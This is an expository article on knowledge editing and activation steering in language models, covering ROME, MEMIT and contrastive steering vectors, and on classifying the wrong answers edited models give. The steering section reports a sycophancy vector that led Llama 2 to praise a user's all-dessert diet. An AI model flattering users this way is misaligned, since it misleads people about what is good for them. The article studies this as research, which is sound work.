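# Substitution errors in language models after knowledge editing and steering

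## How a language model answers a factual question, and how editing and steering change it

A language model given the words "The capital of France is" will nearly always continue with "Paris". Researchers can make it continue with "Rome" instead, either by changing some of its weights, the numbers set during training (editing), or by leaving the weights alone and shifting the model's internal activity while it runs (steering). The resulting sentence, "The capital of France is Rome", is still grammatical, sounds confident, and names a real capital. This is a substitution error, a fluent answer that contains a wrong but related item. Psychologists have long collected such errors from human speakers to work out which step of finding a word went wrong. Whether errors from altered language models can serve the same purpose depends partly on what the alteration changed in the model.

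### From a prompt to an answer

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each position in the prompt has one running vector, the residual stream, and a layer changes it only by adding to it. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, slightly simplified:

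hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here hₗ is the running vector after layer l, aₗ is what the layer's attention heads add, and mₗ is what its feed-forward layer adds. Each attention head adds a weighted mixture of information from the current and earlier positions, which is how the vector at "is" comes to contain anything about France. The feed-forward layer handles one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, damps the negative results, and multiplies by a second matrix. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) unrolls the recursion into a sum of the starting vector and every attention and feed-forward contribution. We can therefore try to change the answer by adding a term to this sum.

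After the last layer the model multiplies the running vector at the final position by an output matrix, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax formula turns them into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only the gaps between logits matter for the ratio of two probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that "Paris" has a logit of 10 and "Rome" a logit of 7. Then "Paris" is e³, or about 20, times as probable. Add 4 to the logit of "Rome" and it becomes about 2.7 times as probable as "Paris", so a model that always picks the top token now answers "Rome". Nothing else in the list had to move. If other capitals already stood fairly high and nonsense stood far below, as one would expect after this prompt, a modest disturbance can make the answer wrong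 without making it ungrammatical.

Research on stored facts usually splits a fact into a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital and Paris. The prompt supplies the subject and relation, and the model has to produce the object. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) uses this example and replaces Paris with London. It draws each new object from other facts with the same relation, so a city replaces a city. The inserted answer, which is the new object that an edit writes into the model, is therefore of the right type. After the edit, the expected answer to the question about France is London, even though it is false. The expected answers stay the same for facts that do not depend on the edited one. Facts that follow from it should change too, and the paper calls these changes ripple effects. For example,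 an edit that moves Rome from Italy to France should also change the model's answer about which country the Colosseum is in.

### Editing

Knowledge editing means changing a model's weights, or data that it consults, so that it gives a new answer about a chosen fact. The easiest method to write down is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced in their paper on locating facts. It changes only the second matrix of one feed-forward layer in the middle of the model. Causal experiments, described in a later section, had pointed to the middle layers' processing of the last token of the subject's name.

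ROME treats the matrix W as a store of key-value pairs. A key k is a vector that goes into the matrix, and the value is the vector Wk that comes out. At the token "France" the key stands for France, and the value, on this hypothesis, carries properties of France into the residual stream. To edit the fact, one picks a key kₑ for the subject and a new value vₑ, then looks for a matrix Ŵ that returns exactly vₑ for kₑ and otherwise fits the stored pairs with the least squared error. The problem has a closed solution:

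Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ, with Λ = (vₑ − Wkₑ) / ((C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀkₑ)

W is the old matrix and Ŵ is the new one. C summarizes the keys that ordinary text produces and how they overlap. It equals KKᵀ, where K is a matrix of such keys, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia. The superscript ᵀ turns a column into a row. Λ is a column vector equal to the difference between the new and old values, divided by a scaling number. The added matrix is called "rank-one" because it is a column times a row, as *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains.

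Multiplying Ŵ by kₑ confirms that the scaling cancels and vₑ comes out. It is more instructive to multiply it by some other key k:

Ŵk = Wk + s(k)(vₑ − Wkₑ), with s(k) = ((C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀk) / ((C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀkₑ)

The factor s(k) is 1 for France. It should be close to 0 for an unrelated subject, and may be somewhere in between for a subject whose key resembles that of France. Since s(k) only scales the change, the disturbance at the edited layer always lies along the line from the old value to the new. The edit can therefore leak its own content into other subjects, but can't write a different error into each of them at that layer. This doesn't determine how later layers transform the leaked content.

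To compute the key kₑ, Meng and colleagues place the subject after 50 random snippets of 2 to 10 tokens and average the vectors that reach the matrix. To find the value vₑ, they use gradient descent to search for a vector that, when it replaces the layer's output at the subject's last token, makes the model predict the new object. The search also penalises changes in what the model predicts after "France is a", so that the model still treats France as a country. Because the key represents only the subject and the relation enters only through the value, a question about the language or currency of France will also retrieve the altered value.

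The effect of an edit may also appear only many layers after the edited matrix. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for inspecting edits, describes a ROME edit at layer 5 of Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B that makes the model name Berlin as the capital of Madagascar. "Berlin" becomes the top-ranked next token only from layer 23 on. The layers in between process the change as usual, which is one reason to be careful about inferring the location of the damage from the output.

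MEMIT, from the mass-editing paper by Meng and colleagues, spreads the required change roughly equally across consecutive feed-forward layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model) and can insert thousands of facts at once. In-context editing leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact before the question, as Cohen and colleagues do with prompts that begin "Imagine that". Other methods fine-tune a few weights on the new fact or train a second network to predict the weight change. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) surveys the types of editing method. Unlearning, a related practice, changes a model so that it no longer produces particular information, typically private or harmful.

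### Steering

Steering changes the running vector directly, at a chosen layer, while the model works on a prompt:

h′ = h + αv

The vector h is the residual stream before the intervention, and h′ is the stream after it. The steering vector v (unrelated to the value vₑ above) is a direction associated with a concept, and the number α sets how far to push the activations along it. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes a positive α as pushing the activations towards the concept and a negative α as pushing them away. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, and its effect ends when the vector is no longer added.

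The commonest way to find v is a subtraction of averages:

v = (mean of h over examples with the concept) − (mean of h over examples without it)

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built their examples from two-choice questions. The prompts in each pair differed only in the answer letter at the end, with one letter matching the target behaviour and the other its opposite, so that everything the prompts shared would cancel. One of the resulting vectors represented sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. The researchers presented Llama 2 7B with the opinion that people should eat only dessert. When they added the vector at layer 13 with a multiplier of 2, the model called this a great idea, but with a multiplier of −2 it declined to recommend the diet. Human readers and GPT-4 both judged that larger multipliers made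 the text worse, so the researchers kept to a limited range.

A second source of directions is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses the residual stream as a combination of many candidate features, only a few of them active at a time. An encoder computes the feature activations f, and a decoder rebuilds the stream from them:

f = ReLU(Eh + b), ĥ = Df + b′

E and D are the encoder and decoder matrices, b and b′ are constant offsets, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and ĥ is the reconstruction. The list f is much longer than h. Each column of D is a direction in the residual stream that is meant to encode one interpretable concept, as *CircuitSteer* (2026) describes. To find useful features, *Qwen-Scope* (2026) compares feature activations between examples with and without a behaviour, takes the features that best separate the two sets, and uses their directions as v.

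Subtracting a "Paris" direction may lower the score of "Paris", but unlike an edit from Paris to London, it doesn't specify a replacement. If the model gives a different answer, that answer depends on which other candidates already had competitive scores and on how later layers process the reduced vector.

Editing and steering are otherwise similar, and *Why Steering Works* (2026) writes both as a term added to an activation. In ROME, the edit adds s(k)(vₑ − Wkₑ), whose size depends on the key, while plain steering adds αv whatever the question is about. A steering vector meant for France is therefore also added when the question is about Brazil. The contextual method named above lets the strength vary with the context.

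The effect of steering depends unevenly on its strength, α. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) models steering as a shift in the log-odds of a concept, and examples in the prompt as evidence that adds to the same log-odds. On five sets of yes-or-no questions about personality and outlook, its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the probabilities that Llama 3.1 8B gave on held-out data. Because probability is an S-shaped function of log-odds, increasing α can have little effect at first and then flip the answer within a narrow range. The questions were not about capitals, but a softmax choice between "Paris" and "Rome" follows the same S shape, so a similar jump there would not be surprising.

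### How researchers score an edit

Edits are usually judged by three scores. Success, or efficacy, measures whether the model gives the new answer to the edited question, paraphrase measures whether it does so when the question is reworded, and specificity, which some papers call locality, measures whether other facts stay unchanged. Meng and colleagues built a dataset for these tests, CounterFact, with 21,919 false facts to insert. For example, an edit might change the location of the Louvre from Paris to Rome. It succeeds if the model then gives "Rome" a higher probability than "Paris" as the location of the Louvre. Specificity is tested on other subjects that share the original answer, such as Notre-Dame, for which "Paris" should still be more probable than "Rome". On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100.0 for success, 96.4 for paraphrase and 75.4 for specificity, compared with a specificity score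 of 78.1 for the unedited model.

All three comparisons involve only two candidates. If, after the edit, the model gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.5 for Notre-Dame, "Paris" 0.2 and "Rome" 0.1, it will answer "Lyon" but still pass, because "Paris" is still more probable than "Rome". In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the general objection that the comparison detects a shift to one particular alternative and can miss a large drift to anything else. This is an especially serious flaw in a score used to study substitution errors.

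Stricter scores can rank editors differently from the lenient two-way comparison. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) scored the same edits in several ways. With GPT-J on CounterFact, MEMIT scored 0.866 on the two-way comparison, the best of four editors, though the unedited model already scored 0.614. When each token of the expected answer had to be the model's most probable next token, MEMIT scored 0.312, the worst of the four. Even this stricter test usually gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer, a practice called teacher forcing. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that scores fall for every editor when the model has to continue from its own output.

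Researchers can also let the model write freely and search the text for the expected answer, but a match may then be accidental. Pohl and colleagues give the example of a model asked to complete a sentence about where the politician Alcide De Gasperi worked. The model wrote about the Italian Parliament, then said he was born "in Rome", and was marked correct because the expected answer was "Rome".

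Another problem is that a mismatch with the reference answer after an edit may have nothing to do with the edit. When Liu and colleagues put 2,000 specificity questions from zsRE, another common dataset, to Llama 3 8B Instruct before any edit, only about 33% of its answers agreed with the reference. They propose comparing the model's output probabilities before and after the edit instead of using reference answers. This is a better measure of how much has changed, but a single distance doesn't show what the model now answers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) goes a little further and searches each generated answer for both the new object and the original one, which at least separates a return to the old answer from other results.

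After an edit that makes London the capital of France, a model might still not answer "London" when asked for France's capital. It might answer "Paris", the old fact; "Rome", the capital of another country; "French", France's language rather than its capital; or "I don't know". Exact-match scoring gives all four responses a zero.

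## A classification of wrong answers after an intervention

Researchers have no standard way of classifying the wrong answers a model gives after an intervention. Psychologists who study aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, can use the fixed categories of the Philadelphia Naming Test. Papers on editing mostly either count failures without sorting them or devise their own labels, as Cohen and colleagues do. The nine classes below combine distinctions from several published schemes. An observer can apply them using only the question, the output, a description of the intervention and a list of true facts about the subject. The definitions of the classes don't depend on what went wrong inside the model, because otherwise inferring the damage from the error would be circular.

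### Nine classes

Suppose an edit has made London the capital of France, while the expected answer for Spain is still Madrid.

| Class | What the observer finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same-type substitution | The answer fits the question but belongs to another subject | "Lisbon" as the capital of Spain |
| Same-subject substitution | The answer is true of the subject but answers another question | "Spanish" as the capital of Spain |
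| Intrusion | The inserted answer or steered concept appears where nobody asked for it | "London" as the capital of Spain |
| Reversion | The old answer to an edited question returns | "Paris" as the capital of France |
| Subject replacement | The model describes another entity under the subject's name | Spain's capital is "Lisbon, where the Portuguese parliament sits" |
| Unrelated entity | The answer is a real name that fits neither the question nor the subject | "Mozart" as the capital of Spain |
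| Partial or blended answer | The answer is a piece of a name, or pieces of two | "Londrid" |
| Omission | The model declines to answer or leaves a blank | "I don't know" |
| Breakdown | Repetition or broken text stands in place of an answer | "the the the the" |

Subject replacement and blends both occur in edited models. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) describes an edit that moved Milan to Japan, after which the model wrote about Milan as if it were another name for Tokyo. In other passages the surname Delon turned into Deloy and then Deloyg. These cases come from 200 outputs that the researchers picked for their low automatic ratings, so they don't show how common such errors are.

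A subject can also lose its identity without taking on another. *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (2023) reports that its editing method sometimes left a famous entity with the new attribute and none of the original ones. Detecting this error requires asking several questions about the same subject to see which facts remain.

### Sorting an answer

Many answers fit more than one description, so the order of the questions matters. An observer can ask the following, and stop at the first one that settles the class:

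1. Does the output contain readable text that does more than repeat itself or the question? If not, it is a breakdown.
2. Does it offer an answer? If not, it is an omission.
3. Is this the expected answer, or an accepted variant of it? If so, it is correct.
4. Is the name incomplete, or a mixture of two names? If so, it is a partial or blended answer.
5. Did the edit target this fact, and is this the old answer? If so, it is a reversion.
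6. Is this the inserted answer or the steered concept? If so, it is an intrusion.
7. Does the rest of the output, or a follow-up question, show that the model is describing another entity? If so, it is a subject replacement.
8. Is the answer true of the subject in some other respect? If so, it is a same-subject substitution.
9. Does the answer have the type that the question calls for? If so, it is a same-type substitution. If not, it is an unrelated entity.

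After the edit to France, a model might give any of three wrong answers to "What is the capital of Spain?" "Londrid" is classified at question 4. "Spanish" is classified at question 8, as a same-subject substitution. "Barcelona" is also classified there, even though it is a city like the correct answer, because it is a large city in Spain and belongs to no other country.

If the model writes only "Lisbon", the answer reaches question 9 and counts as a same-type substitution. If it adds that the Portuguese parliament sits there, question 7 applies instead and the class changes. The single word could come from two quite different failures. The model may have retrieved the capital of the wrong country, or it may have retrieved the right country, Spain, and picked the wrong city. The difference matters a good deal for locating the damage, but most tests of edited models can't detect it because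 they use only a short answer.

"London" is hard to classify. It fits intrusion because it is the inserted answer, and same-type substitution because it is the capital of another country. The procedure classifies it as an intrusion because the edit would explain London specifically, while the question alone would explain any capital. That is a reason to check for intrusion first, but it hardly proves that London came from the edit. A better test is to repeat the experiment with Vienna as the new capital of France. If the answer for Spain changes from London to Vienna, the edit supplied it. If the answer remains London, it probably came from somewhere else. In either case, it is sensible to record both properties and treat the class as a summary of them.

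Intrusion and subject replacement also overlap. In *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2026) edited models that read both images and text, for example to give the name Donald Trump for a photo of Joe Biden. They then asked for Biden's full name without showing an image. After fine-tuning, the model LLaVA gave the new person's name in 99.1% of such tests, which looks as though Trump had replaced Biden. But when shown the photo and asked for facts such as the person's university, the model still gave the original person's facts 72.3% of the time, down from 92.2% before the edit. Correct answers about the new person did not increase. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model still recognises the original person and has only learned to attach another name. By the follow-up test in question 7, this is closer to an intrusion than to a replacement.

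### What published schemes merge

Zhang and colleagues sort failed edits into four types. The edited model may produce meaningless tokens, leave out part of the target answer, write something irrelevant to the fact, or replace key tokens of the target, often keeping fragments of the original answer. They call the last type partial token replacement, and it was the most common overall on zsRE questions. One fine-tuning method was an exception, with irrelevant text making up 47.3% of its errors.

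Meaningless tokens correspond to breakdown, and missing tokens to a partial answer. The other two types, partial replacement and irrelevant text, don't match the distinctions that matter most here. One of the paper's examples is an edit that changes the material of a statue from bronze to limestone. After the edit with AdaLoRA, the model still answered "bronze", a reversion, for which the scheme has no separate type. Partial replacement is the closest fit, but it would presumably also include "granite", a same-type substitution that doesn't restore the old answer. The high share of partial replacements therefore doesn't measure how often the old answer came back. "Nigeria", the country where the statue stands, might be classed as irrelevant text along with "Mozart". Zhang and colleagues attribute these errors to conflict between the old and new knowledge, which is plausible for "bronze" but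 much less so for "granite".

The same study includes a task in which the edit should erase a fact, so "I don't know" counts as success. An omission is an error only when the expected answer is something other than "I don't know".

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DocMEdit*, use a different task. The model receives the introduction of a Wikipedia article and has to rewrite it in line with new facts. The researchers labelled 100 outputs for each combination of model and editing method, and reported the following shares of the errors:

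- Hallucination, meaning added content without support, made up 78.4%.
- Ignoring the update made up 8.6%.
- An unexpected change of style made up 7.7%.
- Misunderstanding the facts made up 5.3%.

The hallucination category is so broad that it can include same-type substitutions, same-subject substitutions, intrusions and unrelated entities, which leaves nearly four-fifths of the errors unsorted. Ignoring the update resembles reversion, but it also covers failures to add a new sentence, which are more like omissions. In the example of misunderstanding, the model should have written that Aremark is a municipality in Østfold county, but it described Østfold instead, putting the new object in the subject's place.

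Classification schemes for unedited models have the same difficulty. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024) defines an entity error as a wrong entity whose correction alone would make the statement true. "Lisbon", "Barcelona" and "London" are all entity errors when given as Spain's capital, but the paper has a separate category for invented entities, which would include "Londrid".

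The closest published match to the split between same-type and same-subject errors comes from a retrieval experiment in *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026). Agarwal copied part of a model's internal state from a prompt about the language of Japan into a prompt about the capital of France, then sorted the outputs by whether the model still answered "Paris", switched to "French" or "Japanese", or gave a mixture. "French" is a same-subject substitution, since it keeps France and changes the relation, while "Japanese" is an intrusion of the copied content. The scheme works well because the experimenter knows in advance which wrong answers to look for. With an ordinary edit or steering vector, the experimenter has no such short list, since a same-type error could be any of almost two hundred capitals.

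### Errors that any damage might produce

A question about a capital restricts the answers to cities. If a model loses all information about Spain but still processes the rest of the question correctly, it should name some city, and this will look like a same-type substitution. A slight drop in the score of "Madrid" can have the same result. The answer "Lisbon" is therefore very weak evidence of where or how the intervention disturbed retrieval.

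Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, measured how much the question contributes to the answer without its subject. They hid the subject from BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, so it had to complete sentences like "... was born in ..." without knowing who was meant. For more than half of the relations, the distribution of its answers correlated above 0.6 with the distribution when it could see the subject. They also built a test set with evenly spread correct answers, where the five most common correct answers for each relation covered under 8% of cases on average, while BERT's five most common predictions covered 52%. Adding a solved example to the prompt made BERT better at naming the right type of thing, but no better at choosing the right entity within that type. Current models know far more facts than BERT, so these figures won't carry over, but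 the pattern is a reasonable guess at what remains when an intervention removes the subject's contribution.

Same-type errors also occur without any intervention. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) reports that BERT gave the religion of Albanians as "Christian", where the dataset's answer is "Muslim". Correcting for the prompt's bias changed the model's answer to "Muslim". *X-FACTR* (2020) examined over 400 errors of unmodified models in three languages and found default answers, such as Athens for Greek questions about places. If an edited model answers "Athens" to a Greek question, the edit may therefore have had little influence on the answer.

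One can measure this bias by replacing the subject with meaningless tokens. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) defines the level of bias as:

bias = 1 − H/Hₘₐₓ

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the candidate answers, which measures how evenly they are spread. Hₘₐₓ is the entropy when all candidates are equally likely. The bias is 0 if the question favours no answer and 1 if the model puts all the probability on one answer. The wording of the question can change these probabilities a lot. For one relation, the probability of the answer "science" averaged 8.3% across templates but reached 52.8% with one template. A control question should therefore have the same wording as the test question.

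The simplest control is the list of runner-up answers before the intervention. Suppose an intervention lowers the logit of the expected answer and leaves all other logits unchanged. The other answers keep their order, so if the top answer changes, the new one must be the old runner-up. In an invented example, "Madrid" has a logit of 12, "Barcelona" 8, "Lisbon" 7 and "Rome" 5. If the intervention lowers the logit of "Madrid" by 5, the model answers "Barcelona". This error shows only that "Madrid" fell relative to "Barcelona". For the model to answer "Rome", the intervention must also have raised the logit of "Rome" by more than 3 relative to "Barcelona". An answer that ranked low before the intervention is therefore more informative than the runner-up.

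A high share of same-type errors isn't conclusive, though, because random noise also reorders the list of candidate answers. A second control therefore applies a random intervention of equal size. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), for instance, obtained semantic, unrelated and no-response errors from noise alone. If random changes and a steering vector both produce 70% same-type errors, that share isn't evidence of an effect specific to the vector.

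"Equal size" needs a definition. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, expresses the strength of steering as the length of the added vector divided by the average length of the running vector at that layer. Across four models and seven behaviours, steering had much larger effects than random vectors of the same length. But two vectors of the same length can disturb a model to very different degrees. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, match interventions by their effect on unrelated prompts instead:

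κ = average of KL(p ‖ p′) over neutral prompts

Here p and p′ are the model's output probabilities before and after steering. The KL divergence measures how far p′ departs from p, and is zero when they are identical. The researchers adjusted the strength of each vector until κ was between 0.09 and 0.11.

Outperforming a random vector is a weak test of a steering vector, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random vector is almost at right angles to the steering vector and probably to much else that the model uses. Luo and colleagues also built a stricter control from the same pairs of examples as the steering vector, but with the sign of each pair's difference flipped at random. On a measure of resistance to sycophancy in Qwen3 14B, the real vector had an effect of 4.23. The top 5% of purely random vectors started at 2.35, and the top 5% of sign-flipped vectors at 4.12. Four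 of the 320 sign-flipped vectors had a larger effect than the real one, but all four pointed in nearly the same direction as it, so the control partly duplicated the vector it was meant to test.

The outcome can also vary between models. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found that Llama responded selectively to the vector for its task, while Qwen responded to several other structured vectors of the same length. The models were tested on different tasks, translation and past tense, which may account for some of the difference.

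An arbitrary disturbance could easily turn one capital into another, but it seems to produce same-subject substitutions only rarely. When Agarwal replaced the copied state with random vectors, the model gave same-subject answers such as "French" or "Japanese" in at most 0.8% of cases. This result comes from four models of up to 8 billion parameters and simple fill-in prompts, but it is a good reason to give "French" more weight than "Rome" as evidence about retrieval.

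Controls after the intervention are of little use if the model was guessing beforehand. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,209 CounterFact questions that GPT-2 XL answers correctly and that researchers had used to study recall. It judged that the model probably answered 510 of them using shortcuts, such as inferring Sweden from a Swedish-sounding name, and that 365 concerned facts too obscure for the model to have memorised. A wrong answer to one of these questions after an intervention may be a new guess replacing a lucky one. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the unedited models already scored between 25% and 32% on the test for giving the wrong person's name. There is no obvious reason for an unedited model to call Biden Trump, so the method of matching answers probably accounts for some of these errors. An edited model's score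 is therefore meaningful only as an increase over the unedited model's score.

### Three measures of confidence

Two models can both answer "Rome" for the capital of Spain but differ in how close they came to giving another answer. The usual measure of confidence is the probability of the answer's first token. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) also uses the margin, which is the difference in probability between the top two tokens. These measures can rank the same two answers differently. If one model gives "Rome" 0.46 and "Lisbon" 0.44, while a second gives "Rome" 0.30 and no other token more than 0.03, the first has the higher probability but a margin of only 0.02, compared with at least 0.27 for the second.

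The margin is often more useful for substitution errors, particularly when measured before the intervention. The gap between two answers' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In the first model, a relative shift of about 0.04 would make "Lisbon" the top answer, but in the second, any rival would need a shift of about 2.3. Almost any disturbance can therefore cause a wrong answer when the margin is narrow. Comparing an edit with a random change is fairer if the questions had similar margins beforehand.

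First tokens can mislead when an answer has several. A model may be nearly certain of "San" and undecided between San José and San Salvador. Semantic entropy avoids this by sampling many complete answers and grouping those with the same meaning:

SE = −Σᵢ p(cᵢ) ln p(cᵢ)

where p(cᵢ) is the probability of group i. If all the samples mean Rome, the result is 0, however the model phrases them. If half mean Rome and half mean Lisbon, it is ln 2, or about 0.69. Saynova and colleagues vary the question instead, and call a prediction confident if it appears among the model's top three for at least five rewordings.

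Assertive wording doesn't show how strongly the model preferred an answer. A model that always picks the top token will write the unhedged sentence "The capital of Spain is Rome" whether the margin is 0.02 or 0.27. Asking the model how sure it is doesn't settle the matter, because its reply is also generated text. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) note in *HACK* that such self-reports are often unreliable.

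## Causal experiments on the stages of factual recall

A wrong answer can show which step of recall was disturbed only if recall has separate steps. Researchers look for these steps by interfering with a model at a chosen layer and token position and recording how the answer changes. Reading the activations alone would not be enough, because a vector can contain information that no later layer uses.

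### Patching and knockout

Activation patching copies a vector from one run of a model into another. Suppose the donor prompt is "The capital of Japan is" and the receiver prompt is "The capital of France is". The experimenter then does the following:

1. Run the model on the donor prompt and save its running vector at one layer and position.
2. Run the model on the receiver prompt as far as the same layer.
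3. Overwrite the vector at the matching position with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers work as usual, and read the answer.

If the model now answers "Tokyo", the copied vector was enough to determine the answer. If it still answers "Paris", the copied vector may have contained nothing specific to Japan, or later layers may have read information about France from a position that the patch did not change.

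Attention knockout blocks a connection between two positions. An attention head gives each position it can read a score, and a softmax turns these scores into weights. If the experimenter sets one score to minus infinity, its weight becomes zero and nothing passes along that connection. The experimenter does this for every head in several neighbouring layers and measures how far the probability of the original answer falls. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) used windows of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking only one layer would prove little, since the information might already have crossed at an earlier one. A wider window makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

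### From the subject to the answer

The experiments that led Meng and colleagues to edit the middle layers used a form of patching called causal tracing, which needs three runs. In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the researchers save every vector. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, with three times the standard deviation of normal token vectors, and the model usually gets the answer wrong. The third run has the same noise, but the researchers restore one vector to its clean value. The indirect effect of that vector is the probability it recovers:

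IE = P(Seattle, with noise and one clean vector) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the feed-forward contributions at this position recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only the attention contributions recovered 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle feed-forward layers retrieve properties of the subject and that attention later copies them to the final position. The noisy runs must have produced many substitution errors, but causal tracing measures only the probability of the right answer.

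Causal tracing locates information about the subject but doesn't show when the final position receives the relation. Geva and colleagues tested this with knockout. When they stopped the final position from reading the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking the other words of the prompt, which express the relation, reduced it by 35% to 45%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. The final position therefore seems to receive the relation before the subject.

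They then examined what the subject's vector contains at that point. Multiplying it by the output matrix gives a ranked list of tokens, which for Iron Man included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Close to half of the top 50 tokens were words that Wikipedia passages associate with the subject. Zeroing ten consecutive feed-forward contributions in the early layers reduced this share by about 88%, while zeroing the attention contributions instead reduced it by less than 30%.

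An enriched vector of this kind contains far more than the answer. On average, the right object ranked only about 1,000th in the subject's list just before attention brought it to the final position, where it ranked first in what the attention layer added. Geva and colleagues found at least one such extraction by an attention layer in 68.2% of prompts, and one by a feed-forward layer in 31.3%. They describe recall as three steps:

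- Early feed-forward layers enrich the subject's vector with many properties.
- The relation reaches the final position.
- Attention heads use the relation to extract one property of the subject.

This account suggests how the two main kinds of related substitution could arise. If extraction fails after enrichment succeeds, the model still has "French" and "Lyon" available. If enrichment fails, the final position has the information that the answer should be a capital, but little information about which one. The evidence is indirect, because Geva and colleagues studied only prompts that the models answered correctly. Their GPT-2 XL sample also appears to be the one in which Saynova and colleagues later found many likely guesses, so some of the averages may reflect guessing as well as recall.

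### Adding subject and relation scores

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) found that some parts of Pythia 2.8B raise the scores of many things connected with the subject, while other parts raise the scores of many things that fit the relation. The correct answer gets the highest score because both groups of parts raise it. This mechanism is cruder than the one in the three-step account, where the relation picks out one property of the subject.

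Their method, direct logit attribution, relies on the running vector being a sum. Apart from a normalising step, the output matrix acts on each term of the sum separately, so the logit of "Paris" is also a sum:

z(Paris) ≈ Σⱼ u · cⱼ

where cⱼ is what component j adds at the final position and u is the row of the output matrix for "Paris". The researchers also divided each attention head's share according to which tokens it had read. They called a head a subject head if the subject's tokens supplied more than ten times as much of the correct answer's score as the relation's tokens did, and a relation head if the opposite was true.

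Subject heads raised the scores of the same properties whatever the prompt asked. One head raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asked for his country. Relation heads raised a wide range of cities for prompts about capitals, largely regardless of the country. When the researchers replaced the activity of the top few relation heads with their activity on prompts about other subjects, the model's performance did not drop on average. Mixed heads showed both effects. The feed-forward layers at the final position raised many answers of the right type without favouring the correct one.

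This evidence comes mostly from one model and a small handwritten dataset. An answer counted as correct if it was among the top ten tokens. Preliminary results also suggested that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject. The additive account still makes a specific prediction about errors, which a small example with invented scores illustrates.

| Candidate | Relation score | Subject score | Sum |
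|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Rome | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Lyon | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| French | 0 | 4 | 4 |

For a prompt asking for the capital of France, softmax turns the summed subject and relation scores into a probability of about 0.97 for "Paris". If an intervention removes the subject scores, "Paris" and "Rome" tie at 5 and get about 0.50 each. Steering with a large negative α can go further and subtract more than the original scores. Subtracting the subject scores twice leaves "Paris" with 1, "Rome" with 5, and "Lyon" and "French" with −4 each, so the probability of "Rome" rises to about 0.98. Subtracting the relation scores twice instead leaves "Lyon" and "French" with 4 each, "Paris" with −1, and "Rome" with −5, so "Lyon" and "French" get about 0.50 each.

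Lost subject information thus produces a same-type substitution, and lost relation information produces a same-subject substitution. The substitution is confident only if one wrong answer scores much higher than the others. Suppose fifty capitals, each with the same scores as Rome, replace it. Subtracting the subject scores twice then leaves each with a probability of about 0.02. The model will still name a wrong capital, but it will be about equally likely to name any of the fifty.

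The example is hypothetical. Real scores vary widely across candidates, and later layers can respond to a change instead of just passing it on. The example also leaves out refusals, although real models have features that distinguish known from unknown entities and may lead the model to answer "I don't know".

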